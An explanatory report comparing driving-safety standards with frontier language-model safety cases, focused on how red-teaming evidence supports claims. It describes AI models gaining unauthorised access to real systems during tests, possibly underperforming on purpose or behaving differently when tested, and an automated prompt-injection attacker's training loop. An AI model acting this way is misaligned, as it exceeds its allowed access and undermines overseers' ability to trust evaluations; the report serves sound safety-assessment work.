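A Cruise robotaxi accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 exposed a different gap. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its November 2023 recall report, Cruise attributed the dragging to the collision detection subsystem, which had classified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore moved the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responds after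 a collision.

Many search set-ups would miss this failure even if they included the first collision, because they stop the simulation as soon as the car hits something, and the dangerous decision came after that. To find it, engineers would have to continue the simulation and score what the car does next. In a safety case, the incident is evidence against both the claim that the car responds safely after a collision and the claim that the failure detector used in testing covers all relevant harm.

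### Positive trust balance

Field data cannot help with the decision to release the first car, since they do not exist yet. Koopman and Wagner designed positive trust balance for this problem. They assume that a developer will have good reasons to expect acceptable safety but too little data to be confident of it. Under their rule, the developer may release the car if four conditions hold:

1. The developer has analysed, simulated and tested the car as far as is reasonably practicable, and the results support an expectation of acceptable safety.
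2. Engineers have followed established safety standards and the best available practice for newer technology.
3. The developer monitors operation, including near misses, and corrects problems without waiting for serious crashes.
4. The organisation has a strong and transparent safety culture.

They explain why they consider testing insufficient with the example of a very large validation programme that has 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose that there are 50 kinds of dangerous event and that each occurs once in 100 million miles. About 18 of them will not appear in the recordings. Together, these 18 occur once every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten is fatal, they cause a death every 54 million miles, so the car would miss a target of one death per 100 million miles even if it handled everything else perfectly.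 The simulation does not help if engineers build it only from recorded events. A search can reach some of the missing events by combining conditions in new ways, so it can help meet the first condition.

The rule depends on learning quickly after release. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the car has half that rate and a 20% chance that it has twice that rate. The expected rate is 0.8 times the human one, which looks acceptable, but the car could still be twice as dangerous as a human driver. If near misses are 100 times as common as fatal crashes, the safer car would have about 5 in its first 10 million miles and the more dangerous one about 20. If the developer judged the car to be the more dangerous one at 11 or more near misses, the chance of error would be less than 1.5% in either case. After 10 million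 miles, even the more dangerous car would probably not have killed anyone.

This reasoning fails if the worst failures can't be predicted from near misses. For instance, counting how often Cruise's cars braked late for pedestrians would not have helped anyone predict what the cars would do after a collision.

Another objection is that two of the four conditions concern what the developer will do later, which an assessor cannot verify at release. The public also bears the risk while the developer learns. Koopman and Wagner partly anticipate these objections by rejecting the argument that a developer may set low validation goals because later updates will fix the bugs. They also suggest small pilot fleets, which must still meet the expectation of acceptable safety. Ratiu and colleagues do not discuss the rule, but their objections to SPIs apply to its third condition: an indicator may give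 too little warning for anyone to respond, and restricting the fleet may not prevent further losses.

Werling and colleagues also reject road tests as the only proof, but unlike Koopman and Wagner, they argue that engineers can use component data from a redundant system to show before release that the car prevents more harm than it causes. Which view is right depends on whether engineers can identify the important uncertainties in advance. If they can, field monitoring confirms an estimate that was already sound. If a heavy tail of unknown conditions remains, the estimate leaves out part of the risk, and it is hard to avoid relying on field data as Koopman and Wagner do.

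### What published safety cases contain

Manufacturers tend to publish the structure of their safety argument and withhold the evidence. Uber's self-driving unit released its safety case framework in July 2019 under a Creative Commons licence. Its head of safety described the top-level claim as that the vehicles are sufficiently safe for public roads. Such a framework shows where test results would go, but not how many failures a search found or what the developer did about them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* notes that many manufacturers instead describe their methods in text-based safety reports.

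The framework that Werling and colleagues drew from BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is more detailed about simulation. Engineers first identify hazard scenarios, which describe undesired behaviour of the vehicle in a particular situation. Validation then proceeds in stages:

1. Factor screening determines which influences, such as weather or the behaviour of other vehicles, matter in a scenario.
2. A dependence analysis examines whether components tend to fail together.
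3. Engineers fit statistical models to data on the influences, on collisions and injuries, and on how often components fail.
4. A stochastic simulation draws random values from these models and estimates the risk.
5. A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the estimate most, so that engineers can collect more data on them.

The risk figure therefore comes from sampling, not from a search for failures. An optimiser would fit best in the early stages, where it could reveal an influence the screening left out or a condition in which two sensors fail together. BMW's engineers would then need data on how often that condition occurs before they could add it to the simulation.

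Werling and colleagues regard stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis as essential and criticise ISO 21448 for only mentioning them. Regulatory approval of a system that drives at up to 60 km/h in motorway traffic jams, a much narrower domain than a robotaxi's, relied on their framework. They chose examples for their paper that are clear but somewhat less realistic, particularly in the numbers, so readers can learn how BMW estimated the residual risk but cannot check the estimate.

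*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a 2026 SAE paper, proposes using UL 4600 for the claim-based structure, including tool qualification and safety culture, and ISO 5083 for risk criteria, validation metrics and layered verification. A developer who follows this proposal would take the acceptance criterion and the metric for a search result from ISO 5083 and use UL 4600 to examine the argument that connects them. The developer would still have to justify how much an individual search contributes, because UL 4600 sets no performance level and an assessor can only judge the reasons given in the safety case.

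## How frontier language-model safety cases use red-teaming results

Developers of frontier models, the most capable language models, choose their own claims and decide how red-teaming results support those claims. They do not have to follow anything like UL 4600's prompt lists. They mostly use red-teaming results to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards make misuse difficult, or that the model does not misbehave without anyone directing it to.

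### From the 2024 proposals to risk reports

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier models in 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four groups: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues described how companies and governments could use safety cases.

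The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, helped write templates for safety cases. One of them, *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), sets out an argument that a model cannot meaningfully help with cyberattacks. The developer breaks the risk into specific kinds of attack, designs test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails them.

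Developers now publish such arguments in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and mainly reports test results, whereas a risk report argues for a conclusion about risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

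The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, of which four depend most on what testers could find:

- **Claim 1:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm undetected.
- **Claim 3:** unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
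- **Claim 4:** the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- **Claim 7:** the threat modelling is sufficient.

Claim 4 is the closest to SOTIF's Area 3, since a context that sets off misbehaviour corresponds to a triggering condition. Claim 7 resembles the claim that a list of conditions for detecting pedestrians contains nearly all those that matter. Testing the listed threats cannot establish Claim 7.

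### Claims that a model lacks a capability

In an inability argument, developers conclude that a model cannot do something because it failed their test tasks. Anthropic concludes more cautiously that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Both conclusions assume that the testers elicited the model's best performance. That assumption may be false because the testers used poor prompts or tools, or because the model underperformed on purpose. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

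*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the test set-up matters. It reports how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could write attacks on another model. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it out, it did about as well as human red-teamers. It did much better when it could query the target and revise, and a copy that OpenAI trained specifically to attack did better still. A developer who ran only the first test would have underestimated what GPT-5.5 could do with a simple tool, and would have underestimated even more what someone could achieve by retraining it.

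A low-risk conclusion can also hold when a capability claim is in doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. That possibility would weaken a safety case that relies on the models being below the threshold, even if the models were not yet dangerous.

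### GPT-Red and the cost of an attack

If a model does have a dangerous capability, the developer can argue that safeguards make it too hard to misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an argument could work. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses this to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up.

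GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, provides the largest published body of automated evidence about safeguards. It mainly targets prompt injection, in which untrusted text, such as part of a web page, tries to make a model act against the wishes of its user or developer. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The training program picks a task, a target model and a goal for the attack, such as leaking simulated private data.
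2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target and revises it, within a limited number of queries.
3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out, such as changing a protected file.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The target earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both models learn from the result.

In early experiments with one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as an optimiser in a driving simulator can settle in one failing region. Training against many targets made the attacks more varied. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

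The company then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6 and measured how well the new model resisted indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives through tools, files or web pages:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks and kinds of task held out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

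Wallace and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.6 is "highly robust to prompt injections and other types of attacks". GPT-Red's success rate of less than 4% supports this only if real attackers are no better than GPT-Red, and there is reason to doubt that this will remain true. In smaller training runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI may therefore have measured the success rate near a low point, before GPT-Red had adapted.

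The third row of the table shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of attacks. OpenAI picked some of them because they had worked well against an earlier target, so this row overstates how often a typical attack would succeed. Scoring errors also keep some results below 100%. But a developer who reported only the first row would make the same model look much better.

A success rate alone also doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the attacks instead always worked in 4% of scenarios and never in the others, repeating a failed attack would not help, but anyone who found a weak scenario could exploit it every time. An attacker can also copy someone else's working attack with almost no effort. The developer therefore needs to state in the safety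 case how many attempts an attacker can make, whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, and how quickly it would notice and block an attack that spreads.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give harmful help that it should refuse. They also note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Their evaluations of GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection, so the claim about "other types of attacks" needs separate evidence. However, the competition scenarios left out a deployed model's additional defences, so a complete product may be harder to attack than these figures suggest.

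### Published attack rates that others cannot reproduce

Published attack success rates vary too much for a developer to show that a test was demanding simply by comparing its rate with them. Saban found headline rates from 42% to 98% for prompt injection against agents that operate a computer. One technique succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another study's 58.3% success rate counted agents that had started to follow the attacker, but agents achieved the attacker's final goal in only 0% to 17% of cases, depending on the model.

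Saban audited six of these studies. In four, the model under attack was no longer available and the researchers had not released the exact text of their most effective attacks, so nobody could repeat the result. Saban also tried handwritten browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 40 attempts that approximated the published techniques succeeded.

The results may have failed to reproduce because newer models resist the techniques, or because the handwritten versions are weaker than the originals. Saban thinks the wording matters most, because automated optimisation finds unnatural phrasing that safety training does not cover. GPT-Red supports this explanation, since it found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.4, although in different tasks from Saban's. But newer models have also improved. Saban reports that Anthropic's system card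 for Sonnet 4.6 gives a success rate of 1.29% for repeated attacks through the browser, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5.

The system card's figure is useful evidence about that set of attacks, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun them because the company has not released them. The figure also provides little evidence about other routes, as Sonnet 4.6's failures in programming tasks showed. Even within the browser, results varied by route. When attacks appeared in screenshots, agents attempted the harmful action in 1 of 30 cases with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 with malicious text in the page's own content. Anyone claiming that a model "resists prompt injection" therefore has to name the kinds of task and the routes that testers covered, much as anyone making a driving claim has to name the operational design domain.

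### What red-teamers are told to look for

The instructions that organisers give red-teamers also influence the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some told red-teamers to make the model behave badly in any way they could, while others named one kind of harm and defined it in detail.

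The researchers then measured the effect of such differences. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One language model used each version to write 100 attacks and refined them automatically. The researchers tried these on five target models, and another language model scored the 20,812 usable responses. The attack success rates were as follows:

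| How precisely the instructions named the harm | Harm to autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole domain | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| One part of the domain | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| One specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions made attacks on autonomy and physical safety less successful, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. The differences were larger for some individual models. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named one severe, specific harm. A developer with a 10% limit would have passed or failed this model depending on which instructions it used.

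Instructions with examples led to a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. The rate was lower for instructions that defined harm (15.1%) than for those that didn't (18.7%). These two comparisons are weaker evidence, because each of the five original texts either had the feature or lacked it, and the texts also differed in other ways. All the factors in the analysis, including the choice of target model, together explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. But the main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a frontier model as attacker and as target.

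Scope is more important for safety cases. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". If the testers' instructions mention only physical harm, a report with no findings about manipulation mainly shows that the testers weren't asked to look for it. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the instructions or, where the exact text could help attackers, describe their main properties.

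### Claims that a model does not misbehave of its own accord

Testers also look for unprompted deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Anthropic calls its collection of these tests an alignment assessment. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a heading under the assessment reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The inference in the August edition is more careful: "The presence of unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely given our alignment assessment".

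The August wording is an improvement because it no longer claims that misalignment is absent. Its unstated premise is that the assessment would probably have found such misalignment if it existed. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 5% chance that the model is misaligned. Detection rates in AuditBench were 35.5% with chat alone and 58% with the best tool. At those rates, and assuming no false alarms, a search that finds nothing lowers the 5% to 3.3% or 2.2%, respectively. Anthropic's assessment may do better or worse, but without a measured detection rate, the conclusion could depend mostly on the initial estimate.

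Besides the assessment, Anthropic bases Claim 3 on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, and on an analysis of how it trained the current models. In its headings, Anthropic rates misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground separately, and "very unlikely" overall. The stronger overall rating is reasonable if the grounds are at least partly independent.

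For example, if "unlikely" means that a piece of evidence divides the odds of misalignment by four and "somewhat unlikely" means that it divides them by two, the four grounds together lower the chance of misalignment from 50% to 1.5%. But if Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models comes largely from the same kinds of test, a blind spot in those tests would weaken both grounds. Counting the two as one ground makes the chance 5.9%, almost four times as high.

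A model that can tell when it is being tested could create such a blind spot. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment. The August report lists the same problem as a limitation.

Records of what models did can supplement these tests, but searches of those records can miss incidents too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts.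 The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The known incidents served as a small positive control, but even if they were a random sample of such incidents, finding all four would show only that the detection rate is above 47%, at 95% confidence. The scan could also have done better on them than on unknown incidents, because its designers knew what they looked like. Because the scan looked for signs of internet access, the result provides no evidence about misbehaviour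 that did not involve it.

In these incidents, the models had been told that they were in a test, but actions that would have been harmless in a simulation affected real systems. This is the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave well only because it recognises a test. Whether the incidents count as evidence of misalignment depends on whether the models had reason to realise that the targets were real.

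### METR's review of the August report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026.

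They reached this conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. In likelihood-ratio terms, they doubted that *q₁*, the chance of finding a problem in an unsafe system, was high enough. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

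The review thus separates the question of whether the risk is low from the question of whether the report shows that it is. METR (2026) had made the same distinction in May, when it agreed with the February report that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. An assessor under UL 4600 could likewise believe that a car is safe and still reject its safety case.

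METR's reasons for agreeing are also temporary. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough, each more capable model weakens the argument, which then has to rely more on the alignment assessment. METR's later finding on the research threshold concerns a different risk, but it suggests that capability limits may not support such arguments for long.

Anthropic could veto the October review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of its method without changing any conclusion. Anthropic had meanwhile announced new arrangements giving independent evaluators greater access to information. For the November review of the section on automated research, METR received extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR was also allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's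 findings depended on the redacted material.

Outsiders also need claims precise enough to check, which more access would not guarantee. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks outside investigators should spend less effort checking the claims in a safety case and more on producing and publishing new evidence.

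The objection applies to Anthropic's claim that misalignment is "unlikely" given its assessment. The claim heading gives no probability, and no single test result would clearly contradict it. A developer could make such a claim easier to check by stating in advance how often the assessment should find planted misalignment and what result would count against the claim. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders judge whether the test was fair, though developers would still need to withhold some attack texts to avoid helping attackers.

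## Guidance that language-model safety cases lack

Developers who want to make claims that outsiders can check have some official guidance, but it mostly covers how to run tests and includes very little on how much weight a safety case should give a red-teaming result.

### What the official guidance covers

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The code is a voluntary way to meet these duties, which the experts who led its drafting assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways,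 and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The code lists red teaming among the acceptable ways to evaluate a model. A company that signs it makes these commitments, among others:

- It sets criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability, and adds a safety margin in case the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.
- Its testers match the abilities of the attackers who might realistically misuse the model.
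- It tests safeguards under attack, and does so more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on them.
- It explains to the Commission's AI Office why the risk is acceptable, and under which foreseeable conditions this explanation would no longer hold.

A company that does all this has most parts of a safety case. Its evaluations also need internal validity (the results are accurate within the test), external validity (they are a good guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. The code's suggestions for showing internal validity include large samples and adequate statistical power. The code also mentions "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave, and these could serve as positive controls. But companies do not have to measure how often their red-teaming finds a known problem, and their risk estimate may be a single word such as "moderate". A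 company could therefore follow the code without saying how much a search that found nothing lowered the risk.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter evaluations that need not meet these standards of rigour. The code gives automated evaluations as an example. A safety case that cites an automated red-teaming run should therefore state whether the run was part of a full assessment.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers only safeguards against misuse. It recommends that a developer state what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming results, tests on existing datasets, and automated checks of robustness, and third parties should either gather it or review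 it. The institute also offers a template of questions, somewhat like UL 4600's prompt elements, but leaves the developer to decide what is sufficient.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case that uses red-teamers' effort to estimate how many attackers would give up. This is the closest official guidance comes to giving red-teaming results a defined role in an argument. But on 12 October 2026, the institute was still setting out which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would develop them with industry.

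*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, also covers misuse. NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. It adds that developers may be unable to match a real attacker's time, resources or rare expertise.

NIST's newer documents on testing concern benchmarks, in which every model gets the same fixed questions. NIST took comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In a related document, AI 800-3, NIST uses statistical models to measure the uncertainty in the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These methods do not directly apply to testing with an attacker that writes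 different prompts for each model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote the document for outside evaluators. The document excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, the two subjects a safety case based on red teaming most needs guidance on. The network says it may address the excluded kinds of evaluation later.

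An international standard could provide the missing guidance without a change to the EU code, because signatories may be able to rely on such standards where they cover the code's provisions.

### Comparison with the driving standards

The table below compares the documents for language models with ISO 21448, ISO 34502 and UL 4600. "Settled" means developers have a rule to apply, even if they still choose the numbers. "Named" means the subject appears in the guidance without a method.

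| Subject | Driving | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown failures | Settled: separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios | Named: open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Acceptance criterion and validation target | Settled: the developer chooses both and justifies them | Criterion named, no validation target |
| Input space and coverage | Input space settled, coverage named | Both named |
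| Search effort | Named: developers justify the effort for each method | Named: developers describe how they tested |
| Weight of an empty search | Silent | Silent |
| Attacker and grader | Named: developers qualify their tools and simulators | Attacker named, grader settled for benchmarks only |
| Retest after a fix | Settled: the process restarts for the modified function | Named: reassessment before a changed model goes on sale |
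| Field indicators | Settled: a measurement, a threshold and a claim | Named: monitoring without thresholds |
| Independent assessment | Settled for the whole safety case | Settled for tests only |

**Known and unknown failures.** CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the EU code first write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. They then add open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. But they have no duty like the one in Clause 11 of ISO 21448 to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, so they can stop after reporting what the open-ended testing found.

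**Acceptance criterion and validation target.** Suppose a company's next risk tier is "the model can guide a beginner through most steps of a cyberattack". Even if this is measurable, it doesn't determine how many test tasks the model must fail, or how many attempts testers must make, before the company may conclude that the model is below the tier. The 30 million km for the emergency braking system, by contrast, followed from the acceptable rate and the chosen confidence. A capability tier also describes what a model can do, whereas ISO's numerical criteria describe how often harm occurs.

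**Input space and coverage.** Developers of automated vehicles must specify an operational design domain, although nobody has set a threshold for how much of it testing must cover. Companies that follow the EU code must test a model with the tools and software they expect it to have in use. They can show external validity by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from reality. This documentation is useful, but it includes no measure of which attacks the testers tried.

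**Search effort.** The EU code is more specific here than the driving standards. It describes 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a typical attempt looked like, but if only 1% of the attempts in a campaign were strong attacks, there is a 95% chance that the sample would include none of them. A good description of a campaign would include the attacking model, the number of attempts and the stopping rule, but the code does not list these details.

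The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This works for a benchmark on which models often succeed and often fail. In red teaming, successful attacks may be so rare that a representative sample contains hardly any. If 20 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a random sample of 500 will contain about one, which is too few to show how often the grader misses harm. Testers therefore also need a set of responses already known to be harmful.

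**Retesting after a fix.** Under the EU code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The code does not specify how to test the repair itself. As in the umbrella example, the company should retest with new variations that it kept out of training.

**Field indicators.** The conditions under which a company's justification would no longer hold would become safety performance indicators if the company attached a measurement and a threshold to each. The EU code also treats near misses as a reason to update the justification, and normally requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and challenges in monitoring after release.

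**Independent assessment.** UL 4600 allows the assessor to work for the same company as the developers. The EU code is stricter and requires that outside evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally. A company may go without them if it searched early, found none who were qualified, and accounts for the additional uncertainty. The evaluators' task is to test the model, so nobody outside the company has to judge the whole argument before release. METR did judge the argument when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but companies arrange such reviews voluntarily. The AI Office receives the company's full report, while the public sees at most a summary.

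### Accidents and deliberate harm

The two fields also differ in the kinds of human behaviour they cover. ISO 21448 excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, for which ISO refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434.

The misuse that remains in scope is not meant to cause harm. ISO distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which makes the consequences harder to control or more severe. A driver commits direct misuse by activating a motorway system in a town, where it ignores a stop sign, while a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt commits indirect misuse. With a language model, direct misuse might be a user asking a customer-service assistant for a medicine dose, and indirect misuse might be a programmer approving an agent's commands without reading them.

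The 2023 edition of UL 4600 has a wider scope than ISO 21448. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. A safety case for a robotaxi might therefore have to consider people who cover its cameras as a prank. The standard leaves out most details of information security, but it requires a security plan and includes some prompts about problems that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. A user who tries to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards resembles the prankster, so UL 4600 is a somewhat better model than ISO 21448 for red teaming that simulates such attempts.

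NIST's draft on misuse covers deliberate harm and excludes accidents, which is the opposite of ISO 21448's scope. The EU code includes both. Three of its four listed risks mainly concern people who use a model to do harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The fourth, loss of control over a model, does not require a malicious user.

SOTIF's exclusion of deliberate harm affects its calculations as well as the division of labour. The calculations rely on an exposure distribution that stays roughly the same whether or not the car has a weakness. For example, low sun does not become more common because a car handles it badly. Attackers, however, look for whatever works and repeat it, so a weakness is exposed more often once they find it.

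Suppose an odd phrasing makes a model give dangerous instructions, and ordinary users type it once in 10 million prompts. At 100 million prompts a day, this causes ten failures a day. If someone publishes the phrasing and 1,000 people try it the next day, failures rise about a hundredfold, although the model has not changed. A failure rate measured from ordinary use before publication would now be far too low, even if it was accurate when measured.

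For deliberate harm, the developer therefore needs criteria based on what attackers do, such as the effort that a first successful attack takes.

Prompt injection falls between the two cases, because the user is innocent but someone else has planted the instructions. The example of stickers on traffic signs in ISO 34502 suggests a division of work in which security specialists identify the attacks outsiders could carry out, and the safety case then has to show what the agent does when it encounters them.

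### Whether to borrow the framework

The case for borrowing from the driving standards is strongest for failures that nobody intended. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained access to real systems during tests they had been told were simulations. In SOTIF terms, the triggering condition was a real internet connection in a supposedly simulated task, and the functional insufficiency was that the models did not reliably recognise the targets as real and stop. Engineers could then look for similar conditions, restrict the models' access, and retest them without first settling whether the models were misaligned, which is much harder to establish.

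The framework also helps by making developers write down what results they would accept before they see them. It also gives them a useful way to break down risk. NIST points out that serious misuse often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. This is similar to how ISO 21448 divides harm into exposure, controllability and severity. A developer could likewise separate the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards from the chance that the answer helps and the attacker can complete the remaining steps.

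There are several reasons for caution:

- **Open-ended use.** A carmaker can exclude snow from the operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, and NIST notes that people may use it in domains that the developer never considered.
- **Missing data.** Carmakers can consult accident statistics and recorded traffic. There is no equivalent record of how many people try to build weapons with a model, or of how far they would get without it.
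- **Awareness of tests.** Nothing in the SOTIF process is designed for a system that may behave differently when it detects a test.
- **False confidence.** A company could describe a red-teaming campaign as "validation" of unknown scenarios even though its prompts represent neither ordinary use nor real attacks.

The first two objections are weaker for a product with a narrow purpose. For example, the developer of a coding agent can specify which tools and files the agent may use and measure what users ask it to do, so the developer could adopt most of the SOTIF process for accidental failures. For deliberate misuse of a general model, it makes more sense to borrow only the parts that do not depend on a fixed exposure distribution, such as separate records of known and unknown failures, retests after each change, and indicators with thresholds.

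Borrowing would not solve the problem of the empty search in either case, because the driving standards do not say what one is worth.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur addresses this gap for language models by calculating how low a rate of harmful answers existing sets of test prompts could demonstrate. The eight sets in the audit each contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If none of AdvBench's prompts elicits a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers to prompts of this kind is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts, the limit would be 0.14%.

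Whether such a limit is good enough depends on how rare the harm is. The table shows how many prompts must all pass for a result to support different claims, according to Kaur's calculations:

| What the developer wants to show | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate would have passed less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate, compared with half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
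| The same odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

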